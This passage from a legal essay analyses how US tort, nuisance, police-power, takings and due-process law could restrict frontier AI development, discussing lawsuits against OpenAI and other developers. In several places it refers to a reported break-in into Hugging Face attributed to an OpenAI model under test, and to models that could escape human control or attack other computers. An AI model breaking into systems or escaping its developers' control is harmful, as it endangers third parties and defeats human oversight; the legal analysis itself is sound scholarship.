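Scholars disagree most about reasonable care. Weil argues that courts should treat training and deploying advanced AI as abnormally dangerous. He thinks nobody knows how to make such systems reliably safe, so even a careful developer leaves a large risk. Bryan Choi, in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024), prefers negligence because it focuses courts on the people who build and manage AI systems and what they did. Judge Richard Posner made a general argument for negligence in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v American Cyanamid* (1990), a case about a toxic chemical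 that leaked from a railway tank car. He saw no need for strict liability because somebody had probably been careless with the car, and care would have prevented the leak. He thought strict liability was useful mainly where care isn't enough, because it gives a company a reason to move a dangerous activity or do less of it.

California's account of the Hugging Face break-in fits Posner's side of this dispute. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames a flawed testing environment and poor oversight. If that is right, OpenAI could have prevented the attack by taking more care, and ordinary negligence would cover it. OpenAI's reply supports the other side. Boone quotes a spokesperson who said the state was singling out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. If every laboratory has the problem despite trying to prevent it, reasonable care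 may not be enough, which is the best argument for strict liability. A developer that defends itself by stressing how hard the problem is could therefore be held liable without proof of carelessness.

The common usage test applies differently to training AI models and deploying them. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, and the Restatement doesn't treat driving, which is also widespread, as abnormally dangerous. Very few companies train frontier models. In *Langan v Valicopters* (1977), a crop duster's pesticide drifted onto an organic farm in Washington State. Crop dusting was widespread in the valley, but the state's Supreme Court held that it wasn't a matter of common usage because few people did it. A court that followed *Langan* would ask how many companies train frontier models, regardless of how many customers they have.

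Under the Restatement, the location of an activity matters because distance protects people. For software, the nearest equivalent to distance is isolation from the internet, since a connected model in the desert can reach the same computers as one in San Francisco. A developer that tests a hacking model on machines with no outside connection is like a company that stores explosives far from town. If the machines are connected, or a capable model can connect them, putting them somewhere remote does not provide that protection.

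Value to the community is the factor that most favours developers. Even California accepts in its complaint that AI could bring scientific breakthroughs and economic growth. A judge might count all of these benefits, or only what the particular training run adds to existing models, which could be far less. The newer *Restatement (Third)* drops place and value as factors. It requires only that the activity be uncommon and create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Developers do worse under that version because they can't offset the danger by pointing to future medicines.

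On balance, training and testing a model with strong hacking abilities is a good candidate for strict liability, while offering an ordinary chatbot to the public is a poor one. The hardest cases are in between, such as selling an autonomous agent that customers connect to their own systems, where much of the danger depends on what the customers do.

### Stopping a danger before anyone is hurt

Strict liability may make a developer more careful, but a victim can sue for damages only after being hurt. An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, can come before the harm. English lawyers call a request for such an early order a *quia timet* action, from the Latin for "because he fears". An injunction is also force in the sense relevant to step 6, because officials can fine or imprison people who disobey it.

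The traditional test is very strict. In *Fletcher v Bealey* (1885), a paper maker near Manchester needed clean river water. An alkali manufacturer upstream was piling up chemical waste that would ooze a poisonous green liquid after some years. The paper maker asked the court to stop the dumping before any of the liquid reached the river. Justice Pearson refused. He held that a plaintiff must prove that the danger is imminent and that the damage would be very substantial, perhaps irreparable. If the plaintiff could still protect himself later, the court should wait. The manufacturer might keep the liquid out of the river by taking care, and somebody might find a way to make it harmless before it began to flow. The paper maker could return to court if the danger became imminent.

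People who fear extinction could easily prove that the damage would be irreparable, and could argue that if they waited, it would be too late to protect themselves. It would be harder to prove that the danger is imminent. A developer could cite METR's review of existing models and argue, as Pearson did about the waste, that somebody may solve the alignment problem before it becomes dangerous. But the paper maker had years in which to sue again, and if a court refuses to act on a fast-moving danger, there may be no chance to bring a second case.

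In *Village of Wilsonville v SCA Services* (1981), Illinois courts ordered a chemical waste site to close before any disaster had happened. The site lay partly inside the village, above an abandoned coal mine, and had permits from state and federal regulators. The village's experts testified that the ground could sink and let toxic chemicals into the soil and water, and that some of the chemicals might react and explode. The company's experts said the site was safe. After a trial lasting more than a hundred days, the judge ordered the company to close the site and dig up everything it had buried there. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld the order, holding that a high probability of harm was enough and that the permits were no defence.

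*Wilsonville* shows that a US court will close a lawful business on its own land because of harm it may cause later. The court rejected the legal counterpart of Rothbard's view, under which the village would have had to wait for the poison to reach it. But "highly probable" is a demanding standard, and Hubinger's estimate doesn't meet it.

Justice Howard Ryan agreed with the result but thought the standard too high. He argued in a separate opinion that the more severe the possible harm, the less likely it should have to be for a court to intervene. This is much more sensible for catastrophes, since a court should not wait until a dam is more likely than not to flood a city. But the rule also needs a minimum probability. Suppose a judge would stop an act with a 50 percent chance of killing one person. If the required probability fell in proportion to the number of people at risk, the judge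 would also have to stop an act with a one-in-16-billion chance of killing eight billion. Nobody can measure odds that small, and opponents of almost any new technology could allege them. Ryan's rule works only if judges also consider how good the evidence is and how much the order would harm the defendant and the public.

*Wilsonville* was also an easier case than AI because the company could bury its chemicals at a safer site. The waste had to go somewhere, and the court objected largely because the company had chosen a very bad place for it. Nobody has identified a safer site for a model that might escape human control, so an order against training it would come closer to a complete ban.

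### California's suit and two requests for a halt

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The complaint's caption cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public officials end a public nuisance, so nuisance is among the claims. According to Boone, Bonta argues that OpenAI endangers critical infrastructure, institutions and the public, and wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. The caption doesn't mention *Rylands* or the law on abnormally dangerous activities.

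California defines a public nuisance as one that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at the same time. OpenAI could reply that the July break-in affected a single company. The state anticipates this in its complaint by describing later incidents and arguing that governments, businesses and ordinary users "should not be forced to take steps and bear the cost" of protecting themselves. This argument also answers Coase. Everyone else could reduce the harm by improving their own security, but the state thinks the company running the experiments should pay to contain them.

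Courts disagree about how far nuisance extends beyond land. In 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that nuisance law didn't cover the marketing of a lawful product. But in *People v ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous. That precedent probably explains why Bonta repeatedly stresses in his complaint what OpenAI knew. It also helps the state that it is challenging OpenAI's own experiments, which are more like an owner's use of a waste site than the sale of paint.

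Bonta can point to break-ins that have already happened and ask the court to prevent more, without having to prove that AI might kill everyone. The past break-ins make the danger look imminent even under *Fletcher v Bealey*. The court's order might require stronger isolation and monitoring without stopping development.

Florida sued OpenAI in June on ten counts, including public nuisance and product liability (The Next Web, *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*). On 28 September it asked for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply before any trial. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, reports that the order would bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. Florida argues in the motion that OpenAI's leaders have "asked the government to tie them to the mast". According to Walker and Lotz (2026), in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT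 development*, OpenAI had already announced a pause in training its most capable models until it had better safeguards, and it responded that rules should apply to the whole industry. That response is partly fair, because a company can want everyone to slow down without agreeing that a court should stop it alone.

Four nonprofit groups avoided that objection on 12 November by suing five developers at once: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the groups want a judge to freeze development of the most advanced models, and that they too argue public nuisance. Much of their evidence comes from the companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,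 of about a 25 percent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

The warning about insurance may be the more useful of the two in court. Judges normally grant an injunction only when damages wouldn't be an adequate remedy, and a developer that tells investors nobody could insure the harm can't easily argue that its victims could sue for damages afterwards. Amodei's 25 percent is weaker evidence because it covers the whole future of AI and includes outcomes short of extinction. It would fail the *Wilsonville* majority's test, though it might pass Ryan's. The groups would also have to connect the danger to what these five companies are about to do. An order from a San Francisco judge wouldn't bind a laboratory in China. By mid-November no court had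 ruled on Florida's motion or on the nonprofits' request.

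## Gunpowder, breweries and the power to ban dangerous property

The nonprofits that sued five AI developers need a judge to find that those companies are creating a serious danger. A legislature can forbid a dangerous use of property in advance, for everyone, without a lawsuit, and American states have done so since the country's first years. Such a ban stops owners by force, which step 6 rules out. It can also destroy much of their property's value, so courts have had to decide whether a state may impose the ban and whether it must pay for the loss.

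The usual justification is the Roman maxim *salus populi suprema lex* (the people's welfare is the highest law). *The Police Power and the Public Health* argues from it that no government can escape a duty to protect citizens from disease, disorder, poverty and crime. In US law the maxim supports the police power, a state's general power to restrict liberty and property for health, safety and welfare. Congress has no general police power, so a national ban on dangerous AI training would have to rest on a narrower power, such as the power to regulate interstate commerce.

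### Gunpowder and a Boston wharf

In 1784 New York's legislature limited the gunpowder people could keep in New York City to 28 pounds in any one place, divided among four jugs or canisters. Anyone who kept more could lose the powder and pay a fine, however carefully they had stored it. The common law of nuisance was weaker because it required proof of carelessness. In *People v Sands* (1806), a New York court held that keeping fifty barrels of gunpowder in a house in Brooklyn was not a nuisance unless the men who kept it had been careless.

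The US Supreme Court accepted such laws in *Brown v Maryland* (1827), although the case was about a Maryland law that required importers to buy a licence before selling foreign goods. Chief Justice John Marshall held that the licence requirement was unconstitutional, but he added that a state could still order an importer to move gunpowder out of a town. He wrote that this power was "a branch of the police power" and ought to remain with the states.

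*Commonwealth v Alger* (1851) set out the theory behind the power to ban dangerous property. The Massachusetts legislature had drawn lines in Boston harbour beyond which nobody could build. Cyrus Alger built a wharf past one of the lines, on tidal land he owned, and was convicted even though the wharf didn't obstruct any ships. Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw of the state's highest court upheld the conviction. Shaw held that every owner of property, however good their title, holds it on the understanding that the state may regulate its use to protect other people. He gave the storage of gunpowder near houses as an example. He also argued that a legislature may ban acts that aren't harmful in themselves, because such acts tend to lead to harm and because people need a definite rule they can know and obey.

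Shaw's argument applies closely to a compute cap. He would have given little weight to the objection that a cap also stops harmless training runs, since Alger's wharf was harmless too. If a legislature had to prove that each wharf or training run was dangerous, it would have no clear line to enforce.

Limits on storing gunpowder are easier to justify than caps on compute, for two reasons. Everyone knew that more gunpowder made a bigger explosion, whereas the amount of compute is a rougher guide to what a model can do. The storage laws also let merchants keep their powder somewhere safer, usually in a public magazine outside town. A legislature that caps compute can't offer developers an equally safe place to train the largest models, so the cap restricts them more.

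### How far the police power reached

The historian William Novak's *The People's Welfare* (1996) collects hundreds of such rules and disputes the common belief that nineteenth-century American governments mostly left owners alone. Towns and states regulated wooden buildings, markets, roads, liquor and infectious disease in great detail, and judges usually upheld the rules. Novak found that those judges treated private rights as subordinate to the people's welfare (*salus populi*), a principle they used alongside the maxim about not injuring one's neighbour. If he is right, an AI developer can't appeal to an older America in which owners used their property as they liked.

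His evidence shows what governments did, but not whether they were entitled to do it. States used the same power against lotteries and brothels, and a libertarian may think they were right to use it against gunpowder but wrong to use it against those.

In "The Proper Scope of the Police Power" (2004), Randy Barnett argues that a state's police power exists to protect people's rights against violation by others. He would let a state prohibit acts that violate rights and regulate rightful acts so that they don't violate rights by accident, but not ban conduct merely because a majority thinks it immoral. He also wants judges to presume in favour of liberty, so that the state has to justify a restriction.

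Barnett's reading would leave the gunpowder laws in place and put a ban on drinking in serious doubt. He wasn't writing about AI, but a rule meant to stop a model from killing people has the kind of purpose he allows. A developer could still argue that training is a rightful act, which the state may regulate but not abolish. Under Barnett's account, the state could easily justify requiring tests before and during training, but it could justify a complete ban only by showing that no safeguard made the training safe enough.

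### Mugler's brewery

In 1880 Kansas voters amended the state constitution to ban making or selling alcohol, except for medical, scientific and mechanical purposes. The legislature put the ban into effect the next year. Peter Mugler had built a brewery in Salina in 1877, when brewing was legal. According to the agreed facts in FindLaw's copy of *Mugler v Kansas* (1887), it was worth $10,000 as a brewery and no more than $2,500 for anything else, so the ban reduced its value by at least three-quarters. He kept brewing without a permit, and the state fined him.

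The brewers argued, among other things, that a state has no right to stop a person from making beer for their own use. Justice John Marshall Harlan answered that prohibition might fail if everyone could brew at home. A frontier developer might similarly claim that a ban shouldn't cover models it trains only for its own staff. That claim is weaker than the home brewer's, because a model can escape even if the company never meant to release it.

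Harlan also wrote in *Mugler v Kansas* that somebody must have the power to decide whether a product is dangerous, or society would be "at the mercy of the few" who are willing to endanger everyone else as long as they can do as they please. He gave that power to legislatures, and said courts should step in only if a law's real object was something other than protecting the community.

The brewers also argued that Kansas owed them the value it had destroyed. Harlan distinguished the police power from eminent domain, under which a state must pay for private property it acquires for public use, such as farmland for a road. Kansas had not acquired the breweries. It had only stopped a use that it considered harmful, and Mugler could still sell the building or use it for something legal. Harlan thought it made no difference that brewing had been lawful when Mugler built, because Kansas had never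 promised to leave its laws unchanged.

A year later, in *Powell v Pennsylvania*, the Court applied the same approach to a ban on imitation butter. Powell had offered to prove that his product was wholesome. According to Justia's summary, the Court left it to the legislature to decide whether to suppress a whole trade, including its harmless products. The ruling helps a state defend a compute cap that covers some safe models, though it would also have helped a state ban almost any product the dairy industry opposed.

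#### The case for paying the brewer

New York's highest court had taken the opposite view in *Wynehamer v People* (1856). A Buffalo tavern keeper had broken the state's new prohibition law by selling liquor. The judges held that the law destroyed property without due process by making it a crime to sell liquor that people already owned. Several of them suggested that a ban limited to liquor made or imported later would be valid. Applied to AI, that rule would let a state ban future chips or models but protect the ones that developers already have.

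Shortly before *Mugler*, the federal judge David Brewer reached a similar result for a Kansas brewery in *State of Kansas v. Walruff*. He pointed to a glucose factory in his own city. Investors had put hundreds of thousands of dollars into it, but some people thought glucose was unhealthy. He asked whether a legislature that came to share that opinion could close the factory without compensation. His point is a good one, because a state that never has to pay for its mistakes has less reason to check whether a product is dangerous before banning it.

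Brewer's argument is more persuasive for glucose than for a model that might escape its developer's control. People who ate glucose chose to eat it, and most people who drank Mugler's beer chose to drink it, but the people a frontier model might kill have made no such choice. However, Harlan could rely on statistics about drink and crime that he thought nobody could deny, and no comparable record exists for AI catastrophes. Nozick agrees with Harlan about compensation, at least where the danger is clear, since he thought the owner of the dangerous factory was owed nothing for lost profit.

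Justice Stephen Field agreed that Kansas could convict Mugler, but he dissented in a companion case about a brewery in Atchison. The statute required officers to shut such places and destroy the liquor, bottles and other property found there. Field thought that once the state had closed a brewery, it had no good reason to destroy liquor that people could still use legally. His distinction between stopping a use of property and destroying the property matters for chips, which have many harmless uses.

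### When a restriction becomes a taking

Harlan's rule put no clear limit on how much value a state could destroy. The Fifth Amendment requires the federal government to pay for private property it takes for public use, and courts apply the same duty to the states. A taking can be a seizure or a restriction severe enough to be treated as one.

In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), brickyard owner Joseph Hadacheck lost more than Mugler had. He had bought land with a rich bed of clay, and Los Angeles later grew around it and banned brickmaking in the area. Quimbee's *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* puts the land's value at up to $800,000 for commercial use, by Hadacheck's own estimate, and under $60,000 for housing. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the ban without requiring the city to compensate him, and called the police power one of the "least limitable" powers of government. It reasoned that a city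 could not develop if existing businesses had a permanent right to stay.

*Pennsylvania Coal v Mahon* (1922) limited the power to ban dangerous uses of property. A mining company had sold the surface of some land but kept the right to dig out the coal beneath it, and the buyer had accepted the risk that the ground would sink. Pennsylvania then banned mining that would make houses collapse. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes held that the state had to pay, because a regulation that "goes too far" is a taking, but he did not define "too far". Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, arguing that a restriction to protect the public from danger is not a taking.

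In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a regulation which removes all economically beneficial use of land is a taking, whatever its purpose. David Lucas had paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots, intending to build houses. Two years later South Carolina banned building there, and a trial court found that the lots had become worthless. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that a state can't avoid compensating the owner by declaring the use harmful, because a legislature can describe almost any rule as preventing a harm. The ban on beach houses, for example, could be described as preventing damage to the coast or as creating a nature reserve.

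Justice John Paul Stevens pointed out in his dissent that the rule oddly gives full compensation to an owner who loses all of the property's value but may give nothing to one who loses 95 percent of it.

#### The nuclear plant on a fault

Scalia allowed an exception for uses that the state's law of property and nuisance already forbade. His example was a nuclear power station found to stand on an earthquake fault. The state may order the company to remove the plant without compensation, even if the land has no other profitable use. The company never had a right to run a reactor there, because that use was "always unlawful", although nobody knew it when the plant opened. Scalia also noted that new knowledge can make a previously lawful use unlawful.

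This is the example in US takings law that best fits a dangerous AI system, because the business was lawful when it opened and the state can act before an earthquake causes a catastrophe. If researchers found that a method of training produces models that escape control, that discovery could be treated like the discovery of the fault. Scalia's reasoning also matches the limits that Honoré and Nozick saw within ownership.

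The danger of an AI system is hard to prove. Geologists can map an earthquake fault, and a court can check their map, but AI researchers disagree about whether the next training run poses any comparable danger. Scalia insisted that a state must identify principles of nuisance or property law that forbid the use, and that reciting the maxim about not injuring one's neighbour isn't enough. Courts would weigh the degree of harm, the activity's social value and how easily anyone could avoid the harm. It counts against the state if other owners in the same position may carry on, so a ban on one developer would be harder to defend under this exception than a ban on all of them.

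Justice Anthony Kennedy agreed with the result but thought nuisance law too narrow a basis for regulating a complex society. He preferred to ask whether the ban defeated the owner's reasonable expectations as an investor. He conceded that this test was partly circular, because what owners can reasonably expect depends on what courts allow.

#### Property that an owner can move

*Lucas* gives less protection to movable property than to land. Scalia wrote that because states have traditionally controlled commerce closely, an owner of movable property "ought to be aware" that new regulation might make it worthless. He cited *Andrus v Allard* (1979), in which the Court upheld a ban on selling eagle feathers, even those dealers had acquired legally.

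Chips are movable business property, so the remark weakens developers' case. But Scalia qualified it, saying that it holds at least where the property's only profitable use is to sell it or to make things for sale. A developer could answer that its chips earn money by running programs, so they resemble a factory's machines more than a dealer's feathers. The case of Mugler's brewery suggests that this answer would help little unless the chips lost nearly all their value.

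### A training ban, a compute cap and seized chips

No court has decided whether any of these measures would be a taking, so we have to rely on cases about other kinds of property. Where a restriction leaves the owner something of value, courts use a looser test from *Penn Central v New York City* (1978). Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, lists its three factors: how much value the owner lost, whether the rule interfered with reasonable expectations the owner had backed with investment, and whether the government's action resembled an ordinary seizure.

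A ban on training frontier models probably wouldn't require the government to compensate developers. A developer could still run existing models for customers on its chips, rent the chips to scientists or sell them, and use the building for something else. Its losses might be enormous, but a large loss alone didn't help Hadacheck. Developers would also struggle to show that a ban defeated their reasonable expectations, since several of their leaders have publicly asked for regulation. And a general ban looks like a safety law, because the government acquires nothing.

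A temporary halt would be even easier for the government to defend in court. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month freeze on all building by landowners around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. A training pause of similar length would leave AI developers far more freedom than those landowners had.

Of the three, a compute cap gives owners the weakest claim to compensation, because it limits only the size of a single run. SpaceX could still use all of Colossus 1 by running smaller jobs. The cap might lower the rent customers would pay, but regulation often lowers property values, and Holmes himself wrote that government could hardly go on if it had to pay for every such loss.

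If the government instead seized a developer's chips, whether for a public research centre or simply to keep them out of use, it would probably have to pay for them. In *Horne v Department of Agriculture* (2015), the federal government had required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop to keep prices up. The Supreme Court held that this was a taking of the raisins and that the growers were due their value. Chief Justice John Roberts explained that owners may expect regulation to reduce the value of their movable property, but don't expect officials to carry it away. At an assumed price of $25,000 a chip, the roughly 220,000 processors in Colossus 1 would cost the government $5.5 billion.

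The government might avoid paying compensation in a few situations. If a developer broke a valid training ban, a court could probably order it to forfeit the machines it had used, much as Kansas could destroy a brewer's illegal stock. In an emergency, officials may sometimes destroy property without paying, as when they pull down a house to stop a fire from spreading. *Miller v Schoene* (1928) allowed Virginia to order the felling of cedar trees that carried a disease dangerous to nearby apple orchards. Unlike idle chips in a warehouse, chips running an escaped model that was attacking other computers would be comparable to the cedars.

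A ban on possessing certain chips falls between regulation and seizure. Maryland banned devices that make guns fire faster and didn't compensate people who already owned them. In *Maryland Shall Issue v Hogan* (2020), a federal appeals court upheld the law. The court relied on the remark in *Lucas* about movable property, and noted that Maryland hadn't required owners to hand the devices to the government. If other courts followed that decision, a state could order owners to get rid of their most powerful chips without compensating them, as long as it didn't collect the chips itself. That distinction seems arbitrary, because the owner loses the chips either way, and the Supreme Court might not accept it for property worth billions.

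Even a developer who wins a takings claim usually gets money rather than permission to continue, because the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes but doesn't stop it from taking the property. Takings law therefore supports only a small part of step 6, since a government that paid for the chips could still switch them off.

### Trade secrets and California's disclosure law

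Developers' strongest takings claims may be over secret information, because publishing a secret destroys it completely. Musser explains that trade secret law is often the only legal protection for AI companies' most valuable work. Model weights come from a mathematical process, not a human author, so copyright probably doesn't cover them, and patents suit few of the industry's improvements.

The main precedent is *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984). Companies that wanted to sell pesticides had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) their research data, and for some years the law guaranteed that the data would stay secret. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, and that the EPA couldn't use data submitted under that guarantee to approve competitors' products unless the original company was compensated. A company had no claim over data submitted without the guarantee,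 because it had no reasonable expectation of secrecy.

A federal appeals court went further in *Philip Morris v Reilly* (2002), striking down a Massachusetts law that could have made tobacco companies' ingredient lists public. Musser notes that the two judges in the majority disagreed about the reason. One treated disclosure as a total loss of property, as in *Lucas*. The other thought the total-loss rule applied only to land, but found that the law failed the three-factor test. Under either judge's reasoning, a government that forced a developer to publish its model weights would probably have to pay compensation.

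California's AB 2013 requires much less than that. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes its main requirement as a "high-level" public summary of the data behind any generative AI system offered to Californians. The summary must cover details such as the data's sources, its approximate size, and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material. Musk's company xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the first deadline. It argued that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, forces it to speak in breach of the First Amendment, and is too vague. OpenAI and Anthropic posted summaries and didn't sue.

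On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), he criticized xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. xAI hadn't identified a particular secret that the law would make it reveal. This is a sensible reason for rejecting the takings claim at an early stage, but it wouldn't apply to a law that required companies to disclose their exact datasets or training methods.

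xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard argument on 18 November. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that the court had published no decision by 28 November and that the duty to disclose remains in force. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so a ruling may leave the takings question open. xAI does have one good point about timing. The law covers models released since January 2022, more than two years before California enacted it, and Sokhansanj thinks this could strengthen the claim that xAI expected to keep its data secret.

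Confidential reporting to a regulator avoids most of this problem, because a secret keeps its value if competitors never see it. California's SB 53, which requires frontier developers to disclose how they test for safety, partly takes this approach. According to Sokhansanj, it lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish, and the state leaves such secrets out of its own public reports. A statute should also specify what officials may do with the information, because in *Monsanto* the EPA already had the data lawfully, and the legal problem was its use of the data to help competitors.

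Musser suggests almost the reverse for some licensing schemes, that the government never promise secrecy. A developer that submits information then can't easily claim to have expected secrecy, and officials can publish the information later if the public needs it. Some scholars object that a state may not make a company give up its property in return for a licence. Musser also recommends letting companies take claims for compensation to arbitration, which the Court approved in *Monsanto*, so that a successful claim wouldn't invalidate the whole statute.

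Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check a developer's claims. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page by a group that supports the law, argues that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against people using AI to make biological or chemical weapons. It also argues that, without information about the data, nobody can tell whether a developer has done this. A regulator could inspect the full list of datasets in confidence and publish only whether the dangerous material had been removed. The public would have to trust the regulator, but the developer would keep its secret and so have little loss to claim compensation for.

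## Lochner v New York and weak protection for economic liberty in the United States

Takings law might compensate a developer for its chips, but it rarely lets the developer continue its work. A constitutional right to economic liberty would let it continue, because a court enforcing that right would strike down the restriction. The US Supreme Court came closest to recognising such a right in *Lochner v New York* (1905), a decision that most American judges and law professors now regard as a mistake.

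### The bakers' sixty hours

In 1895 New York limited work in bakeries to ten hours a day and sixty a week. Supporters of the law argued that long hours in flour dust and bad air, often in tenement cellars, ruined bakers' health. Opponents thought the bakers' union wanted to hurt small bakeries. The state convicted Joseph Lochner, who owned a bakery in Utica, of letting an employee work longer than the law allowed. Gillman, Graber and Whittington (2013) note in *American Constitutionalism* that Henry Weismann, a union leader who had fought for the law, later became a bakery owner and helped represent Lochner.

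The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to take anyone's life, liberty or property "without due process of law". The Court used those words to strike down laws for interfering too much with certain liberties, even though the words seem to require only a fair procedure, such as a trial. Lawyers now call this doctrine substantive due process.

The Court ruled for Lochner by five votes to four. Justice Rufus Peckham wrote that the Fourteenth Amendment protects the right to buy and sell labour, known as liberty of contract. A state could limit that right to protect health, safety or morals, but judges would check that its law was directly connected to that purpose. Peckham found no such connection. He reasoned that baking was less healthy than some trades and healthier than others, and that if so small a risk were enough, a legislature could also limit the hours of lawyers, bank clerks and athletes.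 He suspected that New York's real aim was to regulate bargaining between bakers and their employers.

Peckham did not object to the statute's rules on plumbing, drainage and washrooms, which he thought "may be wise and valid". He said the hours limit affected nobody outside the trade, because clean bread didn't depend on how long the baker worked. People who fear frontier AI worry that it could harm everyone outside the laboratory, so even by Peckham's standards a limit on training is easier to justify than a limit on bakers' hours.

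Justice Harlan, who had written the *Mugler* opinion, dissented with two colleagues. He cited medical writers on bakers' inflamed lungs and swollen legs, but he didn't think the Court had to decide whether they were right. In his view, the law should stand if people could honestly disagree about the danger, and anyone challenging it had to show that it was plainly beyond the state's power. Under that rule, the disagreement between Hubinger and the sceptics would be enough for a court to uphold a law restricting AI training.

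In a dissent that no other justice joined, Justice Holmes wrote that the Fourteenth Amendment "does not enact Mr. Herbert Spencer's Social Statics". Spencer, an English philosopher, held that people may do as they like so long as they leave others the same liberty, which is very close to step 3 of the argument from ownership. Holmes listed ordinary laws that conflict with this principle, such as those on Sunday trading, usury and compulsory schooling. He concluded that the Constitution leaves voters free to reject the principle, but he didn't argue that it was false.

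### Dangerous trades in Lochner's day

The same Court upheld many safety laws. In *Holden v. Hardy* (1898), it voted 7–2 to uphold Utah's eight-hour limit for underground mines and smelters because that work was dangerous. Justice Henry Brown also observed that fear of dismissal often makes employees accept terms they would otherwise refuse.

*Jacobson v Massachusetts*, decided two months before *Lochner*, is closer to AI because it concerned a danger to other people. The city of Cambridge ordered residents to be vaccinated during a smallpox outbreak and fined Henning Jacobson five dollars for refusing. Harlan upheld the fine, writing that a community may protect itself from an epidemic "upon the principle of self-defense, of paramount necessity". Jacobson had offered evidence that vaccination was useless or harmful, but Harlan answered that the legislature may choose which side to believe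 when medical opinion is divided.

Peckham had dissented in both cases. In *Lochner* he nevertheless accepted them as precedents and argued only that baking was different.

*Lochner* would protect a frontier developer only while the danger of its work remained unproven. The developer would have to argue that training a model is more like baking than like mining or spreading smallpox. That argument might defeat a complete ban based on forecasts of extinction, because Peckham refused to uphold a law whose connection to public health was remote, and AI catastrophe lacks the long record that smallpox had. It would fail against rules on testing and containment, because the Hugging Face break-in has already shown the danger and such rules resemble the drainage and washroom requirements that Peckham accepted.

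### How the Court gave up liberty of contract

The Supreme Court began its retreat from *Lochner* in *Nebbia v New York* (1934). New York had set a minimum milk price of nine cents a quart, and Leo Nebbia, a Rochester grocer, undercut it by selling two quarts for eighteen cents with a free loaf of bread. The Court upheld his conviction by 5 to 4. Justice Owen Roberts wrote that a state may adopt whatever economic policy it reasonably believes will promote the public welfare.

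Three years later, in *West Coast Hotel v Parrish*, a chambermaid sued her employer for the difference between her pay and Washington State's minimum wage for women. She won, again by 5 to 4, and the Court overruled an earlier decision against minimum wages. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that the Constitution "does not speak of freedom of contract".

*United States v Carolene Products* (1938) concerned a federal ban on shipping "filled" milk, in which manufacturers replaced the butterfat with vegetable oil. Justice Harlan Fiske Stone wrote that courts would presume that economic laws have a rational basis. In a famous footnote, he suggested stricter review for laws that appear to breach a specific prohibition in the Constitution, obstruct the political process or target minorities. The Constitution specifically protects free speech but not the freedom to run a business.

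In *Williamson v Lee Optical* (1955), the Court took deference much further. Oklahoma barred opticians from fitting old lenses into new frames without a prescription from an eye doctor or optometrist. Justice William O. Douglas, writing for a unanimous Court, conceded that the law might be needless and wasteful in many cases. But he upheld it because the legislature might have thought that prescriptions were often useful, and he didn't ask whether it actually had. He added that a legislature may tackle a problem one step at a time.

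### A licensing law under rational-basis review

Suppose California requires a licence for any training run above 10²⁶ operations, and applicants must pass outside safety tests and pay a $1 million fee. A developer sues, claiming only that the law violates its liberty to run a business. The legal tests a court would apply are well settled.

The court would first ask whether the law burdens a fundamental right. For rights that the Constitution doesn't list, it would probably ask whether the right is "deeply rooted in this Nation's history and tradition". A developer could claim a broad right to earn a living, which has a long history, but the state would describe the right narrowly, as a right to train dangerous models without a licence, which has no such history. The Supreme Court hasn't treated even the right to earn a living as fundamental since the 1930s, so the judge would apply rational-basis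 review.

Next the court would look for a legitimate purpose that the law might serve. Preventing AI systems from attacking hospitals or escaping human control is clearly one, and the state wouldn't have to prove that this was the legislators' real motive. In *FCC v Beach Communications* (1993), a case about cable television, the Supreme Court held that a law may rest on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data", and that a challenger must refute every reason that might support it.

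Finally, a legislature could reasonably think a licence would help, because larger training runs tend to produce more capable models and tests might catch some of the dangerous ones.

Under *Lee Optical*, it doesn't matter that a compute threshold catches some harmless runs and misses some dangerous ones, because the state may start with the largest runs and deal with the others later. The developer might cite METR's finding that existing models pose a low risk. The state could reply that the law is about future models, and it wouldn't need its own expert. If neither side can prove its case, the state wins, whereas the developer would win under Montana's Act.

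Under rational-basis review, courts would uphold many bad laws just as easily. If lawyers persuaded a legislature to let only lawyers use AI to draft wills, a judge could uphold the law by imagining that it protected clients from mistakes. So a court that upholds a licensing law under this test has decided very little about whether the law is wise or just.

### The case for reviving economic liberty

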